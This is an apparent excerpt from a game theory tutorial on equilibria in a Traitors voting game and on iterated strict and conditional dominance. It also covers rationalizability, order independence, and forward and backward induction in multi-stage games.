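| Players left, one a Traitor | Gamble | Comply, Vote-Left to the end | Comply, switch to random voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 7/24 |

The two middle columns show why the unrepaired protocol fails, and the last shows that complying is now better than gambling. The same holds with more players. Write h(n) for the probability that a complying Faithful player wins with n players left. If h(n − 2) is greater than 1/(n − 3), then

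h(n) = 1/n + ((n − 3)/n) × h(n − 2) > 2/n > 1/(n − 1),

so the result for five and six players extends to every larger number.

### The beliefs that support the punishment

Players also need a reason to carry out the punishment. With five or more players left, a single vote cannot save the deviator, so nobody gains by voting for someone else. With four or fewer, one vote can change the result. Suppose four players remain and three of them are due to vote for a deviator, who votes for the next player in the order. If one of the three thinks this next player is the Traitor, voting for the deviator would lose the game, while switching their vote creates a two-two tie and gives the Faithful an even chance of winning.

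Knight therefore assumes that the Faithful believe a deviator is a Traitor until the deviator's role is revealed. If the deviator turns out to be Faithful, they go back to considering all the others equally likely to be Traitors. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to believe about a deviator, because nobody deviates in equilibrium. Knight suggests that players might occasionally break the protocol by mistake, and that Traitors would do so far more often than the Faithful. Players know their own roles, unlike the seller who knows nothing about the product, so it is reasonable to treat a deviation as evidence about the deviator's role.

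With these beliefs, the repaired profile is a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium of the whole game if there is only one Traitor. Knight proves this with the single-deviation principle, checking one vote or one murder at a time. Checking the murders shows that the Traitor should spare a Faithful player who is due for punishment, since the others will vote that player out anyway.

### Two or more Traitors

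Knight proves that, with two or more Traitors, nobody gains by being the first to deviate while n is greater than 2m + 2. Once n falls to 2m + 2 or below, the game can last several more rounds. Knight checked every such late situation with two to four Traitors and found that, if the Faithful vote at random, each Traitor does best by voting with the other Traitors.

Random voting may not be the best response for the Faithful, however, because earlier votes can reveal who the Traitors are. Suppose six players remain, two of them Traitors, and the vote removes one of the Traitors. The other Traitor must have voted for the same person as the removed Traitor did. If a Faithful player sees that only one other survivor voted that way, they know that survivor is the remaining Traitor and do better by voting for them than by voting at random.

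Knight considers a rule under which the Faithful all vote for the first surviving player in the agreed order. This can be better for them than random voting, but the Traitors can choose their earlier murders with the order in mind, which makes the rule worse for the Faithful than random voting in games of the sizes played on television. Knight leaves open what voting rule would complete an equilibrium.

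The repaired protocol would still help the Faithful considerably if they followed it. In a game with 22 players and three Traitors, they would win 22.4% of the time, compared with 5.5% if they voted at random throughout while the Traitors voted together.

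## What does removing strictly dominated strategies prove about equilibrium?

The single-deviation test checks a given strategy profile, and a profile that passes may not be the game's only equilibrium. Iterated strict dominance does not require a candidate profile. If it leaves only one profile in a finite game, that profile is the only Nash equilibrium.

### A game that takes three rounds

In each round, we look in the strategy table for strictly dominated strategies. A strategy is strictly dominated if some mix of the same player's remaining strategies does better against every combination of strategies the others have left. We remove one or more dominated strategies and start the next round with what remains. The procedure stops when no remaining strategy is strictly dominated. We need to check only combinations without randomness, because the payoff against random play is an average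 of the payoffs against those combinations.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **M** | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 1, 3 |

Neither T nor M alone dominates B, because T gives 0 against R and M gives 0 against L, while B always gives 1. But a row player who tosses a fair coin between T and M expects 1.5 against either column. This mix strictly dominates B, as does any mix that gives T a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. It follows that whatever the row player expects the column player to do, at least one of T and M has a higher expected payoff than B, so the row player can improve on B without tossing a coin.

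Before we remove B, the column player might choose R because it gives 3 against B. After we remove B, L gives the column player more than R does against both T (2 instead of 1) and M (1 instead of 0), so we remove R. The row player then gets 3 from T and 0 from M, so we remove M, which leaves (T, L). We could not have removed anything if we had considered only domination by a single pure strategy.

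MIT OpenCourseWare's *Rationalizability* links each round of elimination to an assumption about the players. A rational row player avoids B. A column player who knows this avoids R, and a row player who knows the column player will reason this way chooses T.

Some games take many rounds of elimination. In an example from the textbook chapter *Strict Dominance*, two vendors each choose one of 11 locations in a row, with one customer at each location. Customers go to the nearer vendor, and the vendors split any who are equally near. Location 2 is always better than location 1, and location 10 is always better than location 11. Location 2 survives the first round because it is the best reply to a rival at location 1, where it attracts 10 of the 11 customers. Once location 1 is gone, location 3 dominates location 2. Each round removes the two outermost locations, so after five rounds only location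 6, in the middle, remains for both vendors.

### Why a sole survivor is the only equilibrium

The two parts of the proof show that removing strictly dominated strategies never eliminates a Nash equilibrium and never creates a new one.

No Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, uses a strategy that the procedure removes. To prove this, suppose one does. Take the first round that removes a strategy the equilibrium uses, and let x be that strategy and i the player it belongs to. At the start of that round, the table still contains every strategy that the equilibrium uses, so the mix that dominates x gives player i a higher payoff than x does against the others' equilibrium play. Player i would gain by using that mix whenever the equilibrium calls for x, which contradicts the assumption that the profile is an equilibrium.

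For the other part, suppose a profile s is an equilibrium of the table after some round but not of the table before it. Then some player i has a better reply than sᵢ to the others' strategies s₋ᵢ in the earlier table. Let b be a best reply to s₋ᵢ in that table, which exists because the table is finite. The round must have removed b, since otherwise s would not be an equilibrium afterwards. So some mix of strategies in the earlier table does better than b against everything the others could play, including s₋ᵢ. At least one strategy in that mix then does better than b against s₋ᵢ, which contradicts the choice of b. Repeating this argument for each earlier round shows that s is an equilibrium of the original game.

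*Strict Dominance* gives both proofs for domination by a single strategy, and the same steps work for domination by a mixed strategy. If only one profile is left, it is an equilibrium of the remaining one-cell table and therefore of the original game. Any other equilibrium would also have survived, so this one is unique.

The single-deviation test would take three comparisons to confirm that (T, L) is an equilibrium. T gives 3 against L, compared with 0 from M and 1 from B, and L gives 2 against T, compared with 1 from R. Each comparison takes the other player's choice as given, so the test alone would not rule out a second equilibrium. To remove B, we compared payoffs in both columns without assuming which one the column player would choose, which is why elimination can rule out every other equilibrium.

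Often no strategy is strictly dominated, so elimination removes nothing. In the entry game, Fight is only weakly dominated, and entering is better than staying out only if the incumbent accommodates. Elimination therefore doesn't rule out the equilibrium in which the entrant stays out because of the incumbent's empty threat to fight.

### Does the order matter?

We don't have to remove every dominated strategy at once, so two people could work through the same table in different orders. *Strict Dominance* has a game in which this is possible:

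| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Centre** | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

At the start, Middle dominates Right, and both Top and Centre dominate Bottom. If we remove only Right, Top also dominates Centre, so we could remove Centre next and leave Bottom in the table. Bottom has then lost one of the strategies that dominated it, but Top still dominates it. Once Centre and Bottom are gone, Middle dominates Left, so we end with (Top, Middle). Every other order gives the same result.

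Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel (1990), in *On the order of eliminating dominated strategies*, showed that the order in which strictly dominated strategies are removed from a finite game doesn't affect which strategies remain. Their proof covered domination by a pure strategy, and Osborne and Rubinstein extended the result to domination by mixed strategies in their 1994 textbook. Apt (2010), in *Direct Proofs of Order Independence*, gives a short proof that covers both cases.

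The main step is to show that a dominated strategy stays dominated if we remove other dominated strategies first. Removing opponents' strategies can't change this, because the mix that dominates it then has to do better against fewer combinations of opponents' strategies. If we remove the player's own strategies, the mix might use some of them. But each of those is itself dominated, so we can replace it in the mix with whatever dominates it. If this brings back a strategy we are trying to replace, we drop that strategy and scale up the other probabilities. After finitely many replacements, the mix uses only strategies that remain in the game.

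So if two people begin with different removals from the same table, each can next remove whatever else was dominated at the start, and they arrive at the same smaller table. Apt then applies Newman's 1942 lemma that if a process always stops, and any two first steps can lead to a common result, it has only one possible end.

To see why, suppose some table could lead to two different final tables. The first step towards each gives two tables that can both lead to a common table, and from there to some final table. That final table must differ from at least one of the original two, so at least one of the tables after the first step can also lead to two different final tables. Repeating this argument would let us remove strategies forever, which is impossible in a finite table.

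### What it takes for a strategy to survive

In the three-round game, suppose the row player thinks the column player will choose L with probability p. Then T is worth 3p, M is worth 3(1 − p) and B is worth 1. The better of T and M is always worth at least 1.5, so B is not a best reply to any belief. More generally, a strictly dominated strategy is never a best reply, because for any belief, some strategy in the dominating mix does better.

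The converse, that a strategy that is never a best reply is strictly dominated, is less obvious because the better strategy could differ from one belief to another. Here T is better than B when p is above 1/3, and M is better than B when p is below 2/3. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, proved that in a finite game there is always a single mixed strategy that does better than such a strategy, whatever the other players do. So a strategy is strictly dominated exactly when it is not a best reply to any belief.

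One way to prove this uses an imaginary contest. Player i picks a strategy, and a single opponent picks a combination of strategies for all the other players. The opponent pays i the amount by which i's choice beats x, the strategy in question. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the most that i can guarantee by mixing equals the least that the opponent can hold i to by mixing. If x is never a best reply, then i has a profitable choice against every mix the opponent could use, so this common value is positive. Player i therefore has a mix that beats x against every combination, which means that it strictly dominates x. For B, the contest has these payoffs:

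| Gain over B | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2 | −1 |
| **M** | −1 | 2 |

The row player can guarantee 0.5 by mixing T and M evenly, and the opponent can hold the row player to 0.5 by mixing L and R evenly.

Dean (2017) points out in *Rationalizability* that, with three or more players, the theorem requires allowing a player to believe that the others' choices are correlated. Suppose two people each choose A or B, and a third can bet on the result. Betting on "both A" or "both B" pays 10 if correct, betting on "same letter" pays 5 if correct, and not betting pays 3. "Same letter" always pays the average of the first two bets, so it can be a best reply only if both A and both B are equally likely. If the two people choose independently, each of these results then has a probability of at most 1/4, so the bet is worth at most 2.5, less than the 3 from not betting. But if the bettor thinks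 the two will coordinate, with equal chances of both A and both B, the bet is worth 5 and is a best reply. It is therefore not strictly dominated, even though it is never a best reply to independent choices.

The equivalence holds in every round, so each strategy left at the end is a best reply to some belief about the other players' remaining strategies. It is still a best reply if the player can also choose the removed strategies, because a removed strategy can't be the best reply to such a belief, by the same argument we used to show that no round creates a new equilibrium. Game theorists call strategies with this property *rationalizable*.

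### Several survivors may not form an equilibrium

A best reply to some belief may be a poor reply to what the others actually do. In matching pennies, heads and tails are each a best reply to some belief, so all four combinations survive the procedure, but none of them is an equilibrium. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to play heads and tails with equal probability.

Dean shows how two players who reason carefully could both choose heads. Anne wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. Anne chooses heads because she expects heads from Bob. She thinks Bob will choose heads because he expects tails from her, and that he expects tails because he thinks she expects tails from him. We can continue like this forever without giving anyone an unreasonable choice. But if both choose heads, Bob was wrong about Anne and would have done better with tails.

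Sometimes every surviving combination is an equilibrium. If the vendors have 10 locations instead of 11, locations 5 and 6 survive for both of them. Each vendor gets five customers in all four combinations and cannot gain by moving. So when several combinations survive, we still have to test each one.

Surviving strategies may also appear in no equilibrium at all. Echenique and Friedenberg (2026), in *Iterated Elimination of Dominated Mixed Strategies*, study this game:

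| | R | L | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | 2.1, 0 | 2.1, 1 | 2.1, 1 |
| **U** | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **M** | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |

An even mix of L and C dominates R, so the first round removes R. After that, the procedure can remove nothing more. U is the best reply to L, M is the best reply to C, and D is the best reply to an even mix of the two.

But tossing a coin between U and M is now strictly dominated by D, because it gives 2 against either remaining column while D gives 2.1. It was not dominated while R was in the table, because it gives 4 against R. So a mixed strategy can be dominated even though every pure strategy it uses survives.

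This rules out equilibria in which the row player mixes U and M. Equilibria that use only one of them are also impossible. If the row player sometimes chose U but never M, the column player would choose C, and the row player would then want M. If the row player sometimes chose M but never U, the column player would choose L, and the row player would then want U. So in every equilibrium, the row player chooses D and the column player mixes L and C, with the probability of L between 0.475 and 0.525.

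Echenique and Friedenberg prove that removing dominated mixed strategies too adds at most one round to the procedure. It isn't obvious that the procedure would finish at all, because even a finite game has infinitely many mixed strategies. In their example, the ordinary procedure finishes after one round and the version with mixed strategies after two. Their result also covers many infinite games, as long as payoffs are continuous and the strategy sets are *compact*, a condition that an interval satisfies if it includes its endpoints.

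Researchers who observe only what people end up playing can't always tell whether the strategy behind it was reasonable. Someone who plays U may have chosen it deliberately, which is reasonable if they expect L. They may instead have tossed a coin between U and M, which is not a reasonable response to anything the column player might still do.

### What breaks with infinitely many strategies

Suppose each player names a whole number, 0 or greater, and gets that number as a payoff. A larger number is always better, so every strategy is strictly dominated and the game has no equilibrium. *Strict Dominance* uses this game to show that the order of removal can matter. Removing every strategy at once leaves nothing, but if we first remove every strategy except 0, the procedure stops at (0, 0) because the strategies that dominated 0 are gone. That profile is an equilibrium of the reduced game but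 not of the original.

The proof that no round creates a new equilibrium fails here because there is no best reply to use as b. The other half of the proof doesn't require finitely many strategies, so equilibria of the original game still survive.

*Existence and Uniqueness of Maximal Reductions Under Iterated Strict Dominance* (Dufwenberg and Stegeman, 2002) examines when such failures can occur. False equilibria can't appear if players always have best replies. The order of elimination doesn't matter if the strategy sets are compact and no player's payoff suddenly drops at the limit as that player's own choice approaches some value. If payoffs are also continuous in everyone's choices, some strategies always survive.

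Without such conditions, the procedure may never finish. *Iterated Strict Dominance in General Games* (Chen, Long and Luo, 2007) discusses an example by Dufwenberg and Stegeman with two firms and an outside bettor. Each firm chooses a quantity x between 0 and 1 and gets x(1 − x − y), where y is the other firm's quantity. Its best reply is (1 − y)/2. The first round leaves quantities between 0 and 1/2, the second leaves those between 1/4 and 1/2, and the third leaves those between 1/4 and 3/8. The range keeps shrinking towards 1/3 but does not reach it in any finite number of rounds.

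The bettor has two options, one of which is better only if both firms choose exactly 1/3. We can remove the other option only if we first take the limit of infinitely many rounds of elimination and then continue.

Chen and colleagues propose a procedure that allows this. It also removes a strategy if one that was already removed dominates it. In the number-naming game, 0 is then removed even if it is the only number left, because 1 would still be better. They prove that the result never depends on the order of removal, and that if only one profile is left, it is an equilibrium.

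False equilibria can still appear, however, when several profiles are left. In one example, each of two players chooses a number from 0 to 1. A player who chooses a number below 1/2 gets that number, plus a bonus of 1 if the other player's number is strictly between 2/3 and 5/6. A player who chooses 1/2 or more gets 1 if the other player also chooses 1/2 or more, and otherwise gets the number they chose.

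Every number below 1/2 is dominated by a slightly larger one that is also below 1/2. Once we remove them all, both players get 1 whatever they choose, so every remaining profile is an equilibrium of the reduced game. But in the original game, a player facing 0.75 could get 1.49 by choosing 0.49, and still more by choosing a number closer to 1/2, such as 0.499. The player again has no best reply, so no profile that includes 0.75 is an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues prove that their procedure creates no false equilibria exactly when every player has a best reply, in the original game, to each equilibrium of the reduced game.

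*Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games* (Crescenzi, 2026) compares this procedure with the usual one, considering only domination by a single strategy. The usual procedure is called "nested" because it removes a strategy only if another strategy still in the table dominates it. The two procedures give the same result in finite games. In infinite games, they do so exactly when every table at which the nested procedure can stop meets a condition called *complete boundedness*. This requires that if any strategy in the original game dominates a surviving one, then at least one of the strategies that dominate the survivor is itself undominated. The number-naming game violates this condition because there is always a larger number.

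Crescenzi shows that using the nested procedure can be unsafe even when every order of removal gives the same result. In one example, player 1 chooses from 0, 2/3, 4/5 and so on, or 1, and player 2 chooses from 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and so on, or 1. Both get the smaller of the two numbers, unless both choose 1, when both get 0.

At first, only 0 is dominated. Removing it makes 1/2 dominated, removing 1/2 makes 2/3 dominated, and so on. This is the only possible order of removal, and after infinitely many rounds only (1, 1) remains. Both players get 0 there, but player 1 could get 4/5 by switching to 4/5. Because of this deviation, the procedure of Chen and colleagues also removes 1, leaving no strategies. This is correct because the game has no equilibrium.

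Another approach removes strategies more cautiously. Xuewen Qian and Chen Qu's *Pathologies of iterated strict dominance revisited* (2025) studies a "bounded" version of the procedure, which leaves at least as many strategies as the nested one. They find that it reduces the problem of false equilibria but not the dependence on order.

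## Why must dominance be applied history by history in a multi-stage game?

In the strategy table of a multi-stage game, two plans give the same payoffs whenever play doesn't reach a history where they differ. These ties often prevent strict dominance from removing a plan that contains a bad action. In the entry game, for example, Fight is only weakly dominated because it ties with Accommodate if the entrant stays out.

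If the other players' strategies keep play from reaching the history where a player would take a bad action, correcting that action doesn't change the player's payoff. Strict dominance requires a higher payoff against every combination of the others' strategies, so whenever such strategies exist, correcting that action alone is not enough to establish it.

### Strict dominance in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

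In the twice-repeated prisoner's dilemma, neither player has a reason to cooperate in the last period, but applying strict dominance to the payoff table does not rule out cooperation in either period. Merging duplicate strategies leaves each player with 8, each written as three letters. The first letter is the action in period one. The second is the action in period two if the other player cooperated in period one, and the third is the action if the other player defected. For example, CCD means cooperating first and then copying the other player's first action.

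The first round removes only CCC and DCC, which cooperate in period two whatever the other player did. CDD strictly dominates CCC because it starts the same way and earns 1 or 2 more in period two. DDD strictly dominates DCC for the same reason. CCD also makes a mistake, cooperating in period two if the other player cooperated first, but it does exactly as well as CDD against a player who defects first.

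The procedure then stops, because each of the other six strategies is a best reply to one of the six:

| Strategy | Best reply to | Payoff | Most the player could get with the other first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCD | DCD | 0 + 5 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| CDC | CCD | 3 + 5 = 8 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| CDD | CCD | 3 + 5 = 8 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| DCD | DDD | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| DDC | CDD | 5 + 1 = 6 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
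| DDD | DDD | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

First-period cooperation therefore survives every round. Even cooperation in both periods survives, since that is the result if both players choose CCD.

The first row shows how a tie in payoffs can make another strategy worth playing. A player who expects DCD gives up 1 by cooperating first, then gains 4 because the other player cooperates in return. Cooperating in return is a mistake in the last period, but DCD stays in the table because the mistake doesn't lower the player's payoff against DDD, which never cooperates first.

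### Conditional dominance

To get around these ties, we can compare strategies only on the play that reaches a particular history. A strategy *allows* a history if play can reach that history while the player uses the strategy. A strategy sᵢ is conditionally dominated if it allows some history h for which a mix σᵢ of the player's remaining strategies, all of which also allow h, satisfies

uᵢ(σᵢ, s₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

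for every remaining combination s₋ᵢ of the others' strategies that allows h. At least one such combination must remain. Every strategy allows the start of the game, so ordinary strict dominance is the special case in which h is the start.

In the entry game, we compare the incumbent's actions after Enter, where Fight gives it −1 and Accommodate gives it 1, so the first round removes Fight. Entering then gives the entrant 1 and staying out gives it 0, so the second round removes staying out.

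In the prisoner's dilemma, the first round now removes six strategies instead of two. CCD allows the history where both players cooperated. From there, CDD earns 2 more than CCD if the other player cooperates again and 1 more if the other player defects. The same comparison removes every strategy that cooperates in period two at any history it allows, which leaves CDD and DDD. The row player's payoffs are then:

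| | CDD | DDD |
|---|---|---|
| **CDD** | 4 | 1 |
| **DDD** | 6 | 2 |

The second round removes CDD, so both players defect throughout. With more periods, the procedure removes cooperation in the last period, then in the period before it, and so on back to the start.

Two strategies can conditionally dominate each other at different histories. CDC does better than CCD after both players cooperated, while CCD does better than CDC after only the other player defected. The first round of elimination removes both. This is harmless here because CDD corrects both mistakes.

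Battigalli notes that a conditionally dominated strategy is always weakly dominated in the full table. If a strategy is dominated at a history h, the player can replace its actions from h onward with those of the mix that dominates it. The new strategy does better if the other players' strategies allow h to be reached, and equally well if they don't.

### Best replies at every history

In an ordinary payoff table, a strategy is not strictly dominated exactly when it is a best reply to some belief. In a multi-stage game, the player has a belief at every history. Each belief must fit what the player has seen, and the player updates it by Bayes' rule whenever possible. A strategy is conditionally undominated exactly when some such system of beliefs makes it a best reply at every history the strategy allows to be reached.

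One direction works as it does for an ordinary payoff table. For the other, Pearce's theorem supplies a suitable belief at each history separately, and we have to make these beliefs consistent with one another. We start with the belief for the beginning of the game and update it as long as play does not contradict it. The strategy remains a best reply at histories that have positive probability under this belief, because any improvement there would also have been an improvement at the start. When play contradicts the belief, the player switches to the one that Pearce's theorem supplies for that history.

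Makoto Shimoji and Joel Watson extended this to repeated removal in 1998. They proved that removing all conditionally dominated strategies in each round leaves exactly the strategies Pearce called *extensive-form rationalizable* in 1984. Battigalli (2026), in *Rationalizability in Multistage games*, uses the name *strong rationalizability* and explains the assumptions behind each round. In the second round, a player believes that the others are using first-round survivors at every history those survivors could have produced. Later rounds add the same requirement for later sets of survivors.

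### Different orders, same ending

The order of removal can affect which strategies remain, unlike with strict dominance on a finite table. Chen and Micali (2012), in *The Order Independence of Iterated Dominance in Extensive Games*, illustrate this with a game by Philip Reny. Two players take turns, and each can stop the game or continue:

| Decision | Player | Payoffs if the player stops |
|---|---|---|
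| 1 | Player 1 | 2, 0 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | Player 2 | 0, 2 |

If nobody stops, the payoffs are 3 and 0.

Suppose we remove every dominated plan in each round. Player 1's plan to continue and then stop at decision 3 gives at most 1, so stopping at once dominates it. We also remove player 2's plan to continue at both decisions, because stopping at decision 4 gives 2 instead of 0. Player 1's only remaining plan that reaches decision 2 is to continue again at decision 3. Player 2 therefore gets 2 by continuing at decision 2 and stopping at decision 4, but only 1 by stopping at decision 2. Continuing twice can no longer give player 1 more than 0, so player 1 stops at once.

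If we instead work backward one decision at a time, we remove continuing at decision 4, then at 3, then at 2 and finally at 1. Player 1 again stops at once, giving payoffs of 2 and 0, but player 2's remaining plans now stop at decision 2 instead of continuing.

Chen and Micali prove that this holds generally in finite games with perfect recall and no chance moves. For any two elimination orders, we can match each player's surviving strategies under one with surviving strategies under the other, so that matched profiles lead to the same ending. Even if players use different orders, and each picks a strategy that survives their own, the possible endings are the same as if everyone had used one order.

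Chen and Micali's proof uses a closely related idea called *distinguishable dominance*. One strategy dominates another in this sense if the two lead to different play against at least one remaining combination of the others' strategies, and the first gives a higher payoff against every such combination. Chen and Micali show that, starting from the full game, the two kinds of dominance allow the same orders of removal.

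### A subgame perfect equilibrium that elimination removes

Conditional elimination can reject a profile that passes the single-deviation test. The venue game from earlier, in which player 1 can take a sure payoff instead of entering, is an example. We can call the venues Bach, which player 1 prefers, and Stravinsky, which player 2 prefers. If player 1 stays out, both get 2. If player 1 enters, they choose venues simultaneously:

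| Player 1 \ Player 2 | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Enter, Bach** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Enter, Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Consider the profile in which player 1 stays out and both would choose Stravinsky after entry. It passes every check:

| Decision | Prescribed action | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 at the start | Stay out: 2 | Enter: 1 |
| Player 1 after entry | Stravinsky: 1 | Bach: 0 |
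| Player 2 after entry | Stravinsky: 3 | Bach: 0 |

The profile is therefore subgame perfect. Conditional elimination nevertheless removes it in three rounds:

1. "Enter, Stravinsky" gives player 1 at most 1, so staying out strictly dominates it.
2. After entry, the only plan left for player 1 is Bach. Bach then gives player 2 a payoff of 1 and Stravinsky gives 0, so Stravinsky goes.
3. Entering and choosing Bach now gives player 1 a payoff of 3, so staying out goes.

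Only entry followed by Bach remains, with payoffs of 3 and 1. That profile is also subgame perfect.

Ordinary strict dominance never removes a Nash equilibrium, but the proof does not carry over to the second round here. The proof requires the dominating strategy to do better against the others' equilibrium play. In this equilibrium, player 1 stays out, so Bach and Stravinsky both give player 2 a payoff of 2, and Bach does better only if player 1 enters.

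The result also depends on the outside payoff, because conditional elimination selects Bach only when player 1 gets between 1 and 3 from staying out. If staying out gave player 1 only 0.5, it would no longer dominate "Enter, Stravinsky". Entering and choosing Bach with probability 1/4 and Stravinsky with probability 3/4 would give player 1 an expected 0.75 whatever player 2 chose, so the procedure would remove staying out but leave both venues for both players. If staying out gave more than 3, player 1 would stay out.

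### Forward induction

Player 2 can treat entry as evidence about player 1's plan. Giving up a sure 2 makes sense only if player 1 hopes for 3, so player 2 should expect Bach. Reasoning from a player's past choices to their likely future ones is called *forward induction*. Guarino (2023), in *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction*, traces the idea to Elon Kohlberg and quotes a speech that Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens imagined for the entering player in 1986, which begins, "Look, I had the opportunity to get 2 for sure".

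This argument requires player 2 to keep believing that player 1 is rational even after a surprise. Battigalli calls this *strong belief* in rationality. More generally, players attribute to each other the highest degree of strategic sophistication that fits what they have seen. Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi formalize this principle in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction* (2002).

A weaker assumption is that players believe in each other's rationality at the start but may abandon that belief when surprised. Player 2 could then be certain at first that player 1 will stay out, but expect anything after entry, including Stravinsky. Battigalli shows that this assumption corresponds to one round of conditional dominance followed by ordinary strict dominance on what remains. In the venue game, this procedure removes only "Enter, Stravinsky", so staying out survives.

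The weaker procedure still rules out cooperation in the two-period prisoner's dilemma, but not in the three-period version. With three periods, its single round of conditional dominance removes only cooperation in the last period. This leaves the two-period game with 1 added to every payoff, where strict dominance again stops at six strategies. To rule out cooperation in the first period, we have to apply conditional dominance in later rounds too.

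Forward induction can make an unused option matter. In another of Battigalli's examples, Bob can burn 2 units of payoff before he plays a coordination game with a second player, whom we can call Ann. Bob gets 4 if they coordinate on his favourite outcome, 1 if they coordinate on the other, and 0 if they fail to coordinate. Suppose Ann's payoffs are 1, 4 and 0. Conditional elimination then works as follows:

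1. Burning and then aiming for Ann's favourite gives Bob at most 1 − 2 = −1, while any plan without burning gives at least 0. Bob rules it out.
2. If Bob burns, Ann therefore expects him to aim for his own favourite, and she chooses it too.
3. Burning now guarantees Bob 4 − 2 = 2. Not burning and aiming for Ann's favourite gives at most 1, so Bob rules that out as well.
4. If Bob doesn't burn, Ann again expects his favourite and chooses it.
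5. Bob gets 4 by not burning, so he doesn't burn.

Bob gets his favourite outcome without burning anything. If he had no option to burn, dominance would remove nothing from the coordination game. Guarino credits Elchanan Ben-Porath and Eddie Dekel (1992) with showing how much forward induction can rule out in games of this kind.

In the four-decision game, a rational player 1 stops at once, so player 2 reaches decision 2 only if something has gone wrong. A well-known objection to this reasoning is that player 2 may then have no reason to keep assuming that player 1 is as rational as possible, and that player 1 might gain by pretending to be irrational. Battigalli (1997), in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, answers that the theory is consistent if players share it at the start of the game, but not necessarily at every later history. Players hold a ranked list of hypotheses about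 each other, and after a surprise they adopt the strongest one that still fits. At decision 2, player 2 knows that continuing and then stopping never beats stopping at once, but that continuing twice could have given player 1 a payoff of 3. Player 2 therefore expects player 1 to continue again. This avoids a contradiction, but it rules out strategic pretence by assumption.

The conclusion also depends on which beliefs the players consider possible. *Forward induction reasoning revisited* (Battigalli and Friedenberg, 2012) studies what forward induction implies under different restrictions on those beliefs. Suppose everyone in the venue game takes for granted that player 1 always expects player 2 to choose Stravinsky. Entering is then irrational whatever player 1 plans to do next, so player 2 cannot infer from entry that player 1 will choose Bach. Player 2 may therefore expect player 1 to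 choose Stravinsky, and staying out is consistent with forward induction.

### Procedures that look only forward

A player might instead treat a surprising move as a mistake that doesn't predict later play. Andrés Perea's *backward dominance procedure* uses this idea. Liu (2019), in *Compactification of Extensive Game Structures and Backward Dominance Procedure*, explains that the procedure rests on common belief in future rationality. Whatever has happened so far, players believe that everyone will choose rationally from now on, that everyone believes this, and so on.

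The procedure keeps a separate strategy table for each history, containing only the strategies that allow play to reach that history. If a strategy is strictly dominated in one of these tables, we remove it from that table and from the tables for all earlier histories, but not from the tables for later ones. Conditional elimination instead removes the strategy everywhere, including at later histories.

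In the venue game, staying out dominates "Enter, Stravinsky" in the table for the start, so we remove it there. It remains in the table for the history after entry because that table does not include staying out. Player 2 can therefore still expect player 1 to choose Stravinsky after entering, and the procedure stops. As Chen and Micali show, three endings remain possible. Player 1 may stay out, both may choose Bach, or player 1 may enter and choose Bach while player 2 chooses Stravinsky.

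Backward dominance keeps every subgame perfect equilibrium. At each history, a player's equilibrium plan for the rest of the game is a best reply to the others' equilibrium plans, so no other plan can strictly dominate it while those plans remain in that history's table. All the equilibrium plans are in the table at the start, so no round can be the first to remove one.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, backward dominance gives the same answer as conditional elimination. Defection dominates cooperation in each second-period table, so we remove second-period cooperation from those tables and from the table for the start of the game. First-period cooperation is then strictly dominated too.

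Battigalli describes a similar procedure, *continuation rationalizability*, which is easy to use in games with two stages. We first find the actions that survive iterated strict dominance in each second-stage subgame. We then eliminate strategies of the whole game that are not best replies when players expect only surviving actions in the second stage. Both venues survive in the coordination game, so staying out survives as well. Antonio Penta's *backwards rationalizability* removes beliefs along with strategies. Liu notes that backwards rationalizability and backward dominance both extend backward induction to games in which players do not see everything.

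Chen and Micali prove that every ending that survives conditional elimination, which uses forward induction, also survives backward dominance. In the venue game, conditional elimination leaves only one of the three endings.

### When forward and backward reasoning agree

In most games where players move one at a time, the choice between these procedures does not affect how the game ends. This is true when the game has no *relevant ties*, which means that for any two endings, the player who moves at the last history they share gets different payoffs from them. The entry game meets this condition, but the game of splitting two apples does not, because a responder who is offered no apples is indifferent.

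A finite game in which players move one at a time and there are no relevant ties has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium. Battigalli proved in 1997 that if such a game has no chance moves, every profile that survives conditional elimination leads to the same ending as that equilibrium. The same is true of every profile that survives repeated removal of all weakly dominated strategies.

Chen and Micali's theorem helps to explain why. In these games, backward induction is one order of conditional elimination, and all orders lead to the same outcome, though the strategies can differ. In the four-decision game, player 2 plans to stop at decision 2 in the subgame perfect equilibrium but to continue there under forward induction. Player 1 stops at once in both cases, so play never reaches decision 2.

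The venue game falls outside the theorem because the players choose venues simultaneously. The coordination game has more than one equilibrium, so working backward does not determine the payoff from entering. Forward induction can then use the decision to enter to select among the equilibria.

### Weak dominance and backward induction

Conditionally dominated strategies are always weakly dominated, so we might remove weakly dominated strategies directly from the table. Battigalli shows that, for a given finite game tree, the two procedures remove the same strategies in every round except for a negligible set of payoffs, such as those with certain exact ties.

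In *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, Apt and Simon (2022) prove that weak dominance can also reproduce backward induction exactly if players move one at a time and there are no relevant ties. We start from a last decision. Whenever backward induction rejects an action at a decision, we remove every strategy that allows that decision to be reached and takes that action there.

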